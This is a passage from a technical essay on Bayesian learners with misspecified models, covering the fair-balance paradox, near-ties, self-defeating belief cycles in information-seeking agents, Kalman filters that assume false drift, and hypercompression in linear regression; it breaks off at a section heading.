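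Someone outside the agent could count its large changes of mind. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) define measures of how far a Bayesian's beliefs move and how much the Bayesian's uncertainty falls. They show that the two are equal in expectation and use this equality to derive statistical tests. A Bayesian should rarely make large changes of mind repeatedly while remaining uncertain.

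### The fair-balance paradox

Philosophers and biologists met the same problem when they asked what a Bayesian should believe if none of the options is true. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen, 2017) considers an agent that thinks a fair coin is biased either towards heads or towards tails. Each option covers all the probabilities of heads on its side of one half, with a uniform prior. After a very long run of tosses, the agent's probability for a bias towards heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. This is called the fair-balance paradox because the data favour neither side, so one might expect the agent to end up at 50% for each.

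Autzen tests the result against two principles, and the agent violates both. The indifference principle requires the agent's probability to approach one half. The weaker modesty principle requires only that the chance of strong confidence in either false option, say above 90%, approach zero.

The original paradox is mild for an information-seeking agent because the paradox's two ranges come arbitrarily close to a fair coin. As Autzen points out, the agent's beliefs about the probability of heads concentrate at one half. The agent learns that any bias must be tiny, even if it never learns the direction. Learning the direction can't yield more information than learning the probability, so the expected gain falls at least as fast as about $1/(2n)$ nats.

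Autzen then leaves a gap around one half, so that the agent considers only probabilities at least some distance above or below it. The agent's probability that the coin is biased towards heads ends up near 0 in half of all long runs and near 1 in the other half. The same happens to the agent with only 1/4 and 3/4. If the gap is wider on one side, the agent's probability eventually concentrates on the side closer to the truth.

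The indifference principle is less attractive for an agent that seeks information. If the agent with hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4 stayed at even odds forever, the usual formula would forecast a gain of 0.189 bits from every flip. The total forecast would grow in proportion to $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, although the agent's beliefs never moved and it learned nothing. False confidence is a mistake about the coin, but it lowers the forecast for a while, which gives the agent less reason to keep watching.

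### Equally wrong evolutionary trees

This matters in practice to biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees from DNA. The first Bayesian calculation of this kind gave a tree of the great apes a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 positions in the genetic sequence. Later analyses sometimes gave extremely high probabilities to contradictory trees, depending on which species the researchers included or which model of evolution they assumed.

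In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) trace the problem to comparing models that are almost equally wrong. They begin with a fair coin and an agent that considers only two hypotheses, a 0.4 or a 0.6 probability of heads. After 1,000 flips, the agent gives both hypotheses more than 1% probability in only 27% of runs. After a million flips, it does so in less than 1% of runs. More data makes the agent more confident in one hypothesis, but chance still determines which one.

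Their DNA simulation works the same way. They generated sequences for four species from a "star tree", in which all the lineages split at a single point, and then asked which of the three possible branching trees fitted best, leaving out the star tree. The analysis also assumed that all positions in the sequence evolve at the same rate, although the simulated rates varied. The three trees were therefore equally wrong and made different predictions. With enough data, one of the three received a probability close to 100%, and each tree was equally likely to be the one that did.

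If the true tree is among the options but the model of evolution is wrong, the true tree should be slightly less wrong than the others and eventually get the highest probability, but this can take a lot of data. In one such simulation with 10,000 positions, the analysis gave the true tree a probability below 1% in 25% of data sets and gave a wrong tree a probability above 99% in 16.6% of them.

These results are about separate data sets, whereas an agent at a television watches one data set grow. Over a long run, the agent is nearly certain of one hypothesis at some times and of the other at other times. Its beliefs must pass through even odds to switch between them, and it gains information with each switch.

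### How often near-ties occur and how long they last

Exact ties are generally rare. Kleijn and van der Vaart mention an example with normal distributions on either side of the truth, which they call "somewhat artificial". They also show that a tie cannot occur in a convex class, one that contains every mixture of its members, if hypotheses with identical predictions count as one. For this agent, an equal mixture of the 1/4 and 3/4 hypotheses is a fair coin, so a convex class containing both would include the truth. Exact ties usually come from symmetry. Fair noise with hypotheses at equal distances on either side of it produces a tie without any tuning.

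Near-ties are a more practical concern. Let $\mu$ be the average advantage of the closer hypothesis per observation, in bits, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the evidence from a single observation. The drift in the log odds after $n$ observations is $\mu n$ and the typical fluctuation is $\sigma\sqrt n$. They are equal when

$$n=\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2$$

Well before this point, the agent behaves much as it would in an exact tie. Halving the advantage makes the near-tie last four times as long. If the agent considers 1/4 and 0.74 instead of 1/4 and 3/4, the near-tie lasts about 7,000 flips.

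Yang and Zhu give an example with hypotheses of 0.42 and 0.6, where 0.42 is closer to the fair coin's 0.5. The crossing point from the formula is about 2,400 flips. After 1,000 flips, the agent is more than 99% sure of the worse hypothesis in 14.8% of runs. The chance of this mistake stays above 1% from 36 flips to 11,611. Over an endless run, the agent gains about 12 bits on average, which is finite but far more than its 1 bit of prior entropy. The two hypotheses must err in opposite directions for this to happen. With 0.4 and 0.42, which are both too low, Yang and Zhu find that the better one dominates.

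In *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2020) prove a general version of this result for independent observations. Even when the drift is twice the typical fluctuation, the posterior strongly favours the worse of two models in about one experiment in fifty. Huggins and Miller agree that exact ties are unlikely in practice, but their theorem covers any pair of models that the available data cannot yet clearly separate.

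Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for the effect in two published studies. The first compared nine versions of a model that central banks use to analyse the economy, and gave one of them a probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues recalculated the probabilities on 1,000 resampled versions of the data. In 35% of these, one model had a probability above 99%, but which model it was varied among five. The second study used brain scans to find where the sound of speech enters a network of three regions. The original analysis identified one region with certainty, but some resampled data sets conclusively supported another.

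These two studies show that near-ties happen in real research, but not how common they are. Oelrich and colleagues also use linear regression to work out why the evidence swings so widely. The swings are larger when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when they have many adjustable parameters that they do not share, and when their assumed noise level is too low. A few widely separated hypotheses are therefore riskier than a dense range of similar ones. A dense range also helps an agent watching noise because it is likely to include a hypothesis close to the truth.

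## Choosing what to observe with only wrong hypotheses

If an agent watches one fair coin and all its hypotheses are wrong, it stays interested forever only if two of them are exactly equally close to the truth. Even then, its average gain per flip falls towards zero. An agent that chooses between sources can stay interested without such a tie, because its beliefs determine which source it observes and the observations change its beliefs. This feedback can keep the average gain per flip constant, however long the agent continues.

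### Two fair coins

Suppose there are two fair coins, and the agent considers two hypotheses about them, with equal prior probability.

| | Chance of heads, coin 1 | Chance of heads, coin 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 1/7 | 4/7 |
| Hypothesis B | 4/7 | 1/7 |
| Truth | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the agent could flip only coin 1, it would soon become nearly sure of B and expect to learn little from more flips. B's prediction of 4/7 is much closer to a fair coin than A's prediction of 1/7, with divergences of 0.015 and 0.515 bits per flip. After 20 flips with 10 heads, the odds would favour B by 1,024 to 1. If it could flip only coin 2, the agent would become just as sure of A.

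Now let the agent choose, at each step, the coin with the higher expected information gain from the next flip. If it gives A a probability of 2/3, the entropy formula yields 0.140 bits for coin 1 and 0.131 bits for coin 2, so it flips coin 1. The reason is easiest to see when the agent is almost sure of A. If $\varepsilon$ is the small probability it still gives to B, the expected gain from a flip is approximately

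$$\varepsilon\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(o\mid B)\,\|\,p(o\mid A)\big)$$

The divergence measures how quickly a coin would give evidence against A if B were true. It is 5/7 of a bit for coin 1 and 4/7 for coin 2. Heads on coin 1 are rare under A, so a single head would be strong evidence against A. The agent flips coin 1 whenever it leans toward A, however slightly, and coin 2 whenever it leans toward B. At even odds it has no preference between them.

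When the agent favours A, it flips coin 1. Each head divides the odds in favour of A by four, because heads are four times as probable under B, and each tail doubles those odds. The coin is fair, so the log odds of A fall by half a bit per flip on average. When the agent favours B, it flips coin 2, and the log odds of B fall at the same average rate. The odds therefore tend to move back towards even, whichever hypothesis the agent favours.

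The agent's policy is sensible because it tests its favoured hypothesis where a failure would be most visible, and a true hypothesis would pass the test. Here neither hypothesis is true, and each predicts poorly on the coin the agent flips to test it.

### How much the agent gains

Let the *lead* be the log odds, in bits, of whichever hypothesis the agent currently favours. Tails raise the lead by one. Heads lower it by two, and if that takes it below zero, the other hypothesis becomes the favourite. Write $s_m$ for the long-run share of flips that the agent makes at lead $m$. It can reach a lead of three or more only from one step below, with tails, or from two steps above, with heads:

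$$s_m=\tfrac12 s_{m-1}+\tfrac12 s_{m+2}\qquad(m\ge 3)$$

If the shares shrink by a constant factor $r$ per step, this becomes $r^3-2r+1=0$, or $(r-1)(r^2+r-1)=0$. The only positive solution below 1 is $r=(\sqrt5-1)/2$, about 0.618. Matching the arrivals at leads 0, 1 and 2 gives the remaining shares.

| Lead (bits) | Probability of the favoured hypothesis | Share of flips | Expected gain (bits) | Average realised gain (bits) |
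|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11.8% | 0.152 | 0.180 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 26.4% | 0.140 | 0.198 |
| 2 | 80% | 23.6% | 0.105 | 0.181 |
| 3 | 88.9% | 14.6% | 0.067 | 0.138 |
| 4 | 94.1% | 9.0% | 0.038 | 0.089 |
| 5 or more | 97% or more | 14.6% | 0.012 | 0.029 |

Weighted by these shares, the expected gain averages about 0.095 bits per flip and the realised gain about 0.149, and neither average declines. Over 10,000 flips, the expected gains total roughly 950 bits and the realised gains roughly 1,490, although the agent's prior entropy was 1 bit. The agent that watched one coin with two equally close hypotheses collected about 62 bits over the same number of flips.

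The agent with two coins is also rarely certain, with more than 99% confidence in either hypothesis on only about 6% of its flips. Its forecast for the next flip is too low at every lead, and someone outside the agent could measure this mismatch.

### The agent creates its own tie

The coins don't have to be fair for this to happen. If coin 1 really lands heads with probability $p_1$, A's log odds change by an average of $(1-p_1)-2p_1=1-3p_1$ bits per flip while the agent leans to A, which is negative whenever $p_1$ is above 1/3. The same calculation applies to B and coin 2, so the agent never settles if both coins land heads more than a third of the time.

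If the true probabilities are 0.6 for coin 1 and 0.4 for coin 2, A loses 0.8 bits per flip when the agent favours A, and B loses 0.2 when it favours B. The agent therefore abandons A quickly and B slowly. In the long run, it flips coin 1 a fifth of the time and coin 2 four fifths of the time, because the evidence against A and the evidence against B cancel exactly in those proportions.

An agent on a fixed schedule would hit the right proportions only by luck. With two fair coins, a schedule that used each coin half the time would produce a random walk, much like the one-coin tie, and the gain per flip would shrink. With any other fixed proportions, one hypothesis would win. An agent that chooses what to observe reaches the balance without aiming for it, because whenever one hypothesis gets ahead, the agent collects more data that count against that hypothesis. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian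 Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) analyses learners of this general kind by tracking how often they take each action, rather than starting from their beliefs.

How much time the agent spends on the noise also depends on what else it can observe. Suppose the agent can also flip a third coin, unrelated to the others, whose unknown probability of heads it can learn correctly. When the agent is confident about A or B, the third coin may offer more information, so the agent switches to it. Its belief about the fair coins doesn't change while it is flipping the third. As it learns the third coin's probability, it gains less from each flip, and eventually it returns to the fair coins. If the agent considers every probability for the third coin, the number of flips it spends on the fair coins grows only like $n^{0.69}$, where $n$ is the number of flips of the third coin, so it keeps returning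 to the noise but spends a shrinking share of its time there. If it instead chooses from a short list of probabilities that includes the true one, the gain from the third coin vanishes exponentially and the agent ends up spending nearly all its flips on the fair coins.

### Three regimes

Economists found loops like this in agents that seek profit. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, studied a monopolist who sets a price, observes sales and updates a wrong model of demand. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, explain why the seller's price cycles. The seller assumes that demand is equally sensitive to price at all price levels, but it is insensitive at low prices and sensitive at high ones. After trying a low price, the seller concludes that customers hardly care about price, and raises it. At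 the high price many customers leave, so the seller concludes that they care a great deal, and lowers the price again.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* classifies what can happen when an agent has two wrong models and two actions, or *arms*, that pay random rewards. The agent uses *Thompson sampling*, which means that at each step it draws a model from its posterior and plays the arm that is best under that model. If the same arm is best under both models, the agent always plays that arm, so its beliefs don't affect what it observes. If the best arm differs between the models, the outcome depends on which model better fits the data from each arm on average.

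The paper illustrates the three regimes with the same two models and changes only the true rewards. The first model predicts an average reward of 1 from arm 1 and −1 from arm 2, and the second predicts the reverse.

| Regime | Condition | True average rewards (arm 1, arm 2) | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | Data from each arm favour the model that recommends it | 0.6, 0.2 | The agent becomes certain of one model, and chance decides which |
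| Uniform dominance | Data from both arms favour the same model | 0.7, −0.7 | The agent becomes certain of that model |
| Self-defeating | Data from each arm favour the model that recommends the other arm | −0.2, −0.6 | The agent's beliefs never settle |

In the self-defeating example, arm 1 is the best choice under the first model, which predicts a reward of 1. The arm actually gives −0.2, which is closer to the second model's prediction of −1. Arm 2 gives −0.6, which is closer to the first model's prediction. The agent therefore keeps playing both arms forever, and its belief has a stationary distribution that covers every value between 0 and 1. The evidence for the two models balances when the agent plays arm 1 three quarters of the time. Playing arm 2 the rest of the time lowers its average reward by 0.1 per step, and more data will not reduce this loss.

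The paper also applies the classification to a seller who is unsure whether overall demand is high or low and who is wrong about how strongly customers respond to price. A seller who overestimates their response may settle on one price permanently but cannot cycle between the high and low prices. A seller who underestimates it can cycle if true demand lies in a middle range. In that case, sales at the high price are lower than either model predicts, so the seller shifts towards the low-demand model and lowers the price. Sales are then higher than either model predicts, so the seller shifts back towards the high-demand model and raises the price again.

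### More hypotheses

The more models an agent considers, the harder it is for all of them to survive. Permanent mixing among all of them requires a belief at which the average evidence for and against every model cancels. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* shows that if the effects of the evidence are independent and equally likely to point either way, such a belief exists with probability $2^{1-m}$ for $m$ models, which is one half for two models and 1 in 512 for ten. Even when it exists, it may be unstable, so that the agent's beliefs move away from it.

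This is less reassuring than it sounds, because when some models drop out, the rest follow the same kind of dynamics among themselves. A large class can therefore shrink to two models that keep undermining each other, which is enough to keep an agent interested in noise. Real hypotheses also tend to resemble one another, so evidence is unlikely to affect them independently.

A continuous range of hypotheses is a better protection, because the cycles above depend on a gap between the hypotheses. Suppose the agent with the two fair coins also considers everything between A and B, so that the chance of heads on coin 1 rises from 1/7 to 4/7 as the chance on coin 2 falls from 4/7 to 1/7. The class is still wrong, because the two probabilities always add up to 5/7 and the true ones add up to 1. But the agent's belief now settles on the midpoint, which gives each coin a 36% chance of heads, and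 the expected gain falls roughly like $1/(2n)$ nats. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove convergence for a family of misspecified learners with continuous states and actions, provided that a single number can summarise the agent's beliefs.

### From reward to information

The Thompson-sampling agent seeks reward, so the theorems about it do not cover an agent that maximises information gain. But we can still separate the evidence from the decision rule. The truth and the models determine which model an arm's data favour, while the decision rule only determines how often the agent plays each arm at a given belief. We can therefore also ask which source an information-seeking agent chooses when it is almost sure of a hypothesis, and whether the data from that source support the hypothesis.

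The two coins can produce all three regimes, depending on how often each lands heads. If both coins land heads more than a third of the time, each hypothesis is self-defeating. If coin 1 lands heads 30% of the time and coin 2 is fair, the data from both coins favour A, and the agent settles on A. If both land heads 30% of the time, each hypothesis is self-confirming.

However, the paper's own numerical examples would not make an information-seeking agent cycle, because its choice of arm would not depend on its beliefs. Rewards in these examples are normally distributed with a known spread that is the same on both arms. With two models, the expected information gain then depends only on the agent's current belief and the distance between the models' predictions. That distance is 2 on both arms, so the agent would have no preference between them at any belief. If the distance were larger on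 one arm, the agent would always choose that arm, and its beliefs would settle unless the models were exactly tied there.

In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) note a similar independence in experimental design: in linear regression with a fixed noise level, the most informative next measurement does not depend on any earlier result, so an experimenter could plan the whole sequence in advance. The coins behave differently because a coin's noise changes with its probability of heads. For example, a coin that lands heads one time in seven is more predictable than one that lands heads four times in seven. With three or more hypotheses, an agent's choice can depend on its beliefs even when the noise is fixed, because the best measurement depends on which hypotheses are still plausible.

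### Patience makes the cycle permanent

Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack study an agent that is closer to an information seeker, because it values information for the later profit it can bring. The agent is a seller with three possible prices, labelled −1, 0 and 1, and two hypotheses about the profit each would bring.

| Price | Profit under hypothesis 0 | Profit under hypothesis 1 | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|
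| −1 | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |

Price 1 is best under hypothesis 1, but its true profit is closer to what hypothesis 0 predicts. Likewise, price −1 is best under hypothesis 0, but its true profit is closer to what hypothesis 1 predicts. The seller learns nothing from price 0, because both hypotheses predict the same profit there.

A seller who cares only about immediate profit chooses price 0 whenever the probability of hypothesis 1 is between 1/4 and 3/4. The evidence pushes the seller's belief into this range, where learning stops. A patient seller thinks it worth giving up some profit now to find out which hypothesis is true, so it never chooses price 0 and its belief cycles forever. A seller is patient enough for this when its discount rate is below the threshold $6/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in profits.

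In this example the impatient seller does better. Price 0 loses 0.3 per unit of time and the informative prices lose 1.3, so the patient seller keeps losing an extra 1 per unit of time for information that never settles its belief. With a correct model, a sufficiently patient seller would eventually find the best price. An agent that values only information is an extreme case of patience, since it would never choose price 0 while an informative price was available. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if their agent always finds an informative action best and both certainties are self-defeating, its belief returns to every value between 0 and 1 with probability 1.

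Fudenberg and colleagues raise the objection that such an agent would notice that it never makes up its mind, and they give two replies. The first is that every sequence of profits is possible under the agent's hypotheses, however improbable, so a Bayesian never has to reject them. The second is that the analysis describes what an agent does before it tests its model and gives it up. Both replies apply to the two coins, where no sequence of heads and tails rules out A or B.

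### When learning stops too early

An agent that chooses what to observe can also keep a wrong belief because of its choices. Suppose both coins land heads 30% of the time and the agent favours A. It then flips coin 1, where A's prediction of 14% is closer to the truth than B's 57%, so each flip gives an average of 0.1 bits of evidence for A. Coin 2 would give the same amount of evidence against A, but the agent doesn't flip it while it favours A. It becomes certain of A, its expected gain goes to zero, and it loses interest in the noise while still wrong about both coins. If the coins landed heads 35% of the time instead, the agent would never settle.

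Economists usually attribute learning that stops too early to the cost of experimenting. Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that a monopolist who always sets the price that looks most profitable today may never discover a better one. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, an agent's beliefs fit everything its own actions reveal but may be wrong about actions it never tries. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) stress in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that the beliefs can be wrong in this way even when the agent's model class is correct, because untried actions produce no data.

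*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) points out that when an agent's model class is wrong, its beliefs can depend on its own actions even if it never stops experimenting. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent's action is best given its belief, and its belief is the hypothesis that comes closest to fitting the data this action produces. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) show in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* that if the agent's behaviour settles, it can settle only on a stricter version of such an equilibrium.

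An agent can end up in this position even when its experiments carry no penalty and it seeks only information. Sloman and colleagues fitted a straight line to data from a curve, choosing each measurement for its expected information gain. The measurements did not represent the range over which the line had to predict, so the fitted line did not approach the best straight line for that range. Choosing measurements this way did not cause this problem when the model class included the true curve.

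## Models that misjudge the size of the noise or expect it to change

In the coin examples, none of the agent's hypotheses about what it was trying to learn were correct. An agent can also have the right answer among its hypotheses but misjudge the size of the noise, which changes how fast it loses interest. Such an agent may also expect the answer to change when it doesn't, which can keep it interested forever.

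Suppose an agent repeatedly weighs the same stone on an unreliable scale. Each reading is the stone's true weight plus an independent, normally distributed error. Once the agent knows the weight well, further readings are almost pure noise.

### What one reading is worth

The agent's belief about the weight is itself a normal distribution. Let $P$ be its variance just before a reading, and $R$ the variance that the agent assumes for the scale's error. The agent is unsure about both, so it predicts that its squared prediction error will average $P+R$. The *Kalman filter*, the standard method for updating beliefs of this kind, moves the estimate by a fraction

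$$K=\frac{P}{P+R}$$

of the prediction error $e$ and reduces the variance from $P$ to $(1-K)P$. The KL divergence of the new belief from the old one is then, in nats,

$$\mathrm{IG}=\tfrac12\Big[-\ln(1-K)-K+K\,\frac{e^2}{P+R}\Big]$$

By the agent's own prediction, $e^2$ averages $P+R$, so the last two terms cancel and the expected information gain is

$$\mathrm{EIG}=-\tfrac12\ln(1-K)=\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac PR\Big)$$

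If the squared errors really average $r$ times what the agent predicts, the average realised gain is $\mathrm{EIG}+\tfrac12K(r-1)$.

The forecast does not depend on the readings. The agent could compute $P$ for every future step before its first reading, so even a long run of large errors would not change how much it expects to learn next.

### Noise that is larger than the agent assumes

Suppose the agent correctly takes the weight to be constant and starts with almost no idea what it is. Before the $n$th reading, the variance of its estimate is $R/(n-1)$, so $K = 1/n$. The expected gain is about $1/(2n)$ nats, as for any model with one unknown parameter. Because $R$ cancels out, the agent expects the same gain whether or not it is right about the noise.

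The realised gain from the $n$th reading is about $r/(2n)$ nats, where $r$ is now the true noise variance divided by the assumed one. If the true variance is four times the assumed one, the agent expects 0.0072 bits from the hundredth reading and gains 0.029 on average. The agent's calculated standard error is half the true one, so an ordinary fluctuation counts as a large change of belief. The gain is four times what the agent expects at every stage, but it still falls towards zero as readings accumulate.

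An agent that plans by expected gain therefore behaves as if its noise estimate were correct, but an agent that receives realised gain as a reward and learns from experience which source yields the most does not. Suppose this second agent can also weigh another stone on a scale whose noise it knows. The $m$th reading of that stone yields $1/(2m)$ nats on average, and the $n$th reading of the first stone yields $4/(2n)$. These gains are equal when $n=4m$, so an agent that keeps them equal takes four fifths of its readings on the scale whose noise it has misjudged. That share stays the same even as both gains shrink towards zero.

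The agent can avoid this by treating the noise variance as a second unknown and learning it from the readings. Its predicted errors then come to match the actual ones, and $r$ approaches 1.

### A drift that does not exist

Now suppose the agent has the noise right but thinks that the stone's weight changes a little between readings, by a random amount with variance $Q$. Each reading reduces the agent's uncertainty and each supposed change adds to it. The variance stops shrinking when the two balance, which happens when $P^2/(P+R)=Q$, or

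$$P=\frac{Q+\sqrt{Q^2+4QR}}{2}$$

If $Q$ is 1% of $R$, this gives $P=0.105R$ and $K=0.095$. The agent then expects to gain $\tfrac12\ln 1.105 = 0.050$ nats (0.072 bits) from the next reading, whether it has already taken a hundred readings or a million.

The earlier limits on total gain do not apply here, because the agent thinks there is something new to learn at every step. It assumes the weight drifts, so it loses 0.072 bits of certainty about the weight between readings and regains them at the next reading. This is a case of *apparent learnability*, in which the agent wrongly predicts that more observation will teach it something.

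If the weight is actually constant, the agent's squared errors average about 5% less than it predicts, and its realised gain is 0.069 bits per reading, slightly below the forecast. The last seven readings always count for half of its estimate, so the estimate keeps varying around the true value, with a standard deviation 0.22 times that of the noise. An agent that assumed a constant weight would have reduced this ratio to 0.01 after 10,000 readings.

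When the assumed drift variance $Q$ is small, the permanent gain is about $\tfrac12\sqrt{Q/R}$ nats, so making $Q$ a hundred times smaller reduces the gain only tenfold.

This can severely affect what the agent does. For example, the agent may also be able to weigh a second stone on an equally noisy scale, and correctly assume that this stone's weight is constant. After ten readings of the second stone, the expected gain from another is smaller than the gain the agent permanently expects from weighing the first stone. An agent that always picks the higher expected gain therefore weighs the second stone at most ten times, then returns to the first stone forever.

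Any method that gradually discards old data has a similar effect, even if its designer didn't mean to assume a drift. Suppose an agent averages only the last ten readings and drops the oldest just before taking a new one. Every new reading then takes it from nine readings to ten, a gain of $\tfrac12\ln(10/9)$ nats, or 0.076 bits. Neural networks that overwrite what they learned earlier can have this effect too.

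If the agent also gives some prior probability to no drift, its class is well specified again. With an assumed drift of 1%, the evidence against drift grows by about 0.036 bits per reading on average, apart from a small correction. After 1,000 readings the odds against drift are usually more than a million to one, and the gain then fades as usual.

### Both mistakes together

An agent can assume a false drift and underestimate the noise as well. If its squared errors average four times what it predicts, the formula gives a realised gain of $0.050+\tfrac12\times0.095\times3$, or 0.193 nats. That is 0.28 bits per reading, with no decline. (The true noise variance must be about 4.2 times the assumed one for this, because the agent's predicted errors already include some allowance for drift.)

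| Agent's model of a constant weight | Expected gain at reading 10,000 (bits) | Average realised gain (bits) | Does it fade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.000072 | 0.000072 | Yes |
| Noise variance four times too low | 0.000072 | 0.00029 | Yes |
| False drift of 1% | 0.072 | 0.069 | No |
| False drift, squared errors four times the prediction | 0.072 | 0.28 | No |

Underestimating the noise therefore does not harm the forecast in either case. It does multiply the realised gain, which matters most when the model wrongly assumes drift, because that assumption already keeps the gain from fading.

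### Real information that soon expires

If the weight does drift at the assumed rate, the agent really gains 0.072 bits per reading, and it needs them to keep its estimate up to date. Their value depends on how long they stay useful.

*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) illustrates this with two coins that pay a dollar for heads. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, and at each step there is a 99% chance that somebody replaces it with another coin from the bag. Tossing the second coin reveals which kind it is, which gives almost a full bit of information. But the coin will probably have been replaced by the next step, so the toss provides only about 0.00007 bits about all later tosses. An agent that valued information about the current coin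 would toss the second one forever.

A Thompson sampling agent draws a hypothesis from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. It makes nearly the same mistake, even though it seeks reward rather than information. It tosses the second coin at least 49.5% of the time and earns at most 75 cents per step, when it could earn 99. With many replaceable coins, 99% of which always land tails, it earns at most 2 cents per step. Liu and colleagues found that variants of Thompson sampling for changing environments do not solve the problem. They improve the agent's estimate of the present state but do not account for how soon that estimate will be out of date.

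Their alternative, *predictive sampling*, draws a sequence of future rewards from the agent's beliefs. It then uses those rewards to estimate the present one and chooses the action with the highest estimate. For the replaceable coin, future tosses reveal little about the present coin, so the estimate stays between about 25 and 75 cents and the agent always tosses the first coin. In an environment that does not change, predictive sampling behaves exactly like Thompson sampling.

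The analysis uses *predictive information*, which measures only what an observation reveals about future rewards. Liu and colleagues prove that its total cannot exceed the initial entropy when the environment is constant, and show that it typically grows in proportion to time when the environment keeps changing.

Valuing information this way would not solve the problem for the agent with the false drift. When the drift variance is 1% of the noise variance, the agent calculates that about 0.035 of the 0.072 bits concern later readings. Counting only those bits would halve its interest in the stone, but the remaining half would never fade, because the agent uses its own incorrect model of change to judge how long information lasts. Liu and colleagues assume throughout their analysis that the agent knows how quickly things change, although they note that it could often estimate this from past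 data.

### A real drift that the agent does not expect

The opposite mistake makes an agent stop learning too soon. Suppose the stone's weight drifts between readings, with a variance 1% that of the noise, but the agent assumes the weight is constant. The agent's estimate is the average of all its readings, so the 10,000th reading moves it by only a ten-thousandth of the prediction error. By then the estimate is typically wrong by almost six standard deviations of the noise, but the agent calculates its error as about a hundredth of one standard deviation. It expects to gain only 0.000072 bits from the next reading, so it would stop weighing the stone if almost anything else offered information.

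The realised gain, by contrast, levels off at an average of $Q/(6R)$ nats, or 0.0024 bits, per reading, which is more than thirty times the forecast at reading 10,000. It levels off because the estimate falls further and further behind, so the squared errors grow roughly in proportion to $n$ and offset the shrinking factor $1/n$. The realised gain also exceeded the forecast for the agent that underestimated the noise, but that agent had nothing to learn, whereas this one does. The direction of the errors distinguishes the two cases, though their size does not, because a lagging estimate is wrong in the same direction for long stretches, which pure noise would not cause.

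### Noise that varies from place to place

Estimating the noise variance from data corrects a wrong noise level only if one level fits everywhere. Suppose an agent weighs two stones on two scales, one with four times the noise variance of the other, but its model allows only a single noise level. Whatever level it settles on, the realised gain per reading is four times as high on the noisier scale after the same number of readings. An agent that follows realised gain again spends four fifths of its time there, even though it has not misjudged the average noise.

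Unequal noise can also distort what an agent believes about the quantity it is trying to learn. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested this in linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of input variables plus noise. Their Bayesian learner had 51 models, with 0 to 50 inputs, and learned the weights and noise level within each. All the models assumed the same noise level at every data point.

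This was true in the control experiment, where the outcome depended on the first four inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, and the noise variance was 1/40. In the other experiment, a fair coin decided the type of each point. Half the points were "easy", with all inputs and the outcome exactly zero. The rest followed the control experiment's rule but with a noise variance of 1/20, so the average was still 1/40. The model with four inputs, the correct weights and a noise variance of 1/40 was therefore the closest hypothesis in both experiments. No model could predict the outcome with a lower expected squared error.

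In the control experiment, the learner found the right model and predicted well. With the easy points included, it came to favour models with many unnecessary inputs and was overconfident about its predictions. In Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), a longer early version of the paper, the average squared error was about three times the best achievable until around the hundredth point. The learner then recovered slowly, and recovery took much longer when the largest model had 100 inputs instead of 50. Grünwald and van Ommen think that with infinitely many models the learner would never recover, although their experiments cannot prove this.

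This is surprising because the easy points lie exactly on the line that the learner should find. It also shows how much Kleijn and van der Vaart's results on misspecified models depend on their conditions, which are stricter than those for a correct model.

### Why the needlessly complex models win

The closest hypothesis must use the same noise level everywhere. At the easy points, it predicts zero with a variance of 1/40 even though the outcome there never varies, so it gives the actual outcome a much lower probability density than a smaller variance would. A model with many inputs can overfit the noisy points it has already seen, which allows a smaller noise level. Its badly chosen weights do no harm at the easy points because the inputs there are zero. It therefore predicts zero there with a very small variance and scores very well on half the data.

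At the other points, a single complex model would often make confident, wrong predictions. But the learner averages over many such models, whose weights differ. The averaged prediction is spread out where the inputs are large and narrow where they are zero, so it imitates noise that varies with the input, which no single model in the class can do.

Although the average consists mostly of bad models, it can therefore predict better than the closest hypothesis when the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, because the same logarithm measures how compactly one could encode the data. It should almost never happen if the model is right. In one run, after about 90 data points, the average was ahead by a margin that had a probability below $e^{-30}$, less than one in ten trillion, under the learner's own assumptions.

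So the learner's beliefs give good probabilities for outcomes but a poor estimate of the regression line. Grünwald and van Ommen say that anyone who cares only about the logarithmic score should keep ordinary Bayesian updating. The problem cannot arise in a convex model class, but making this class convex would require adding mixtures of any number of normal distributions, which is impractical.

The experiment did not measure information gain, but it came close. Grünwald and van Ommen track how much better the averaged prediction scores than a hypothesis drawn at random from the learner's beliefs, a difference they call the *mixability gap*. By Bayes' rule it equals

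$$\sum_h p(h)\ln\frac{p(o)}{p(o\mid h)}=\sum_h p(h)\ln\frac{p(h)}{p(h\mid o)}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(h)\,\|\,p(h\mid o)\big)$$

which is the realised information gain with the two distributions swapped. The two versions can differ in size, but both are zero only if the observation leaves the learner's beliefs unchanged. In the run with hypercompression the gap stayed large until about the hundredth point and then almost vanished. The learner's beliefs were still moving a great deal, and an agent with a reward for such movement would have earned it from data whose only unusual feature was uneven noise.

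### Giving the data less weight

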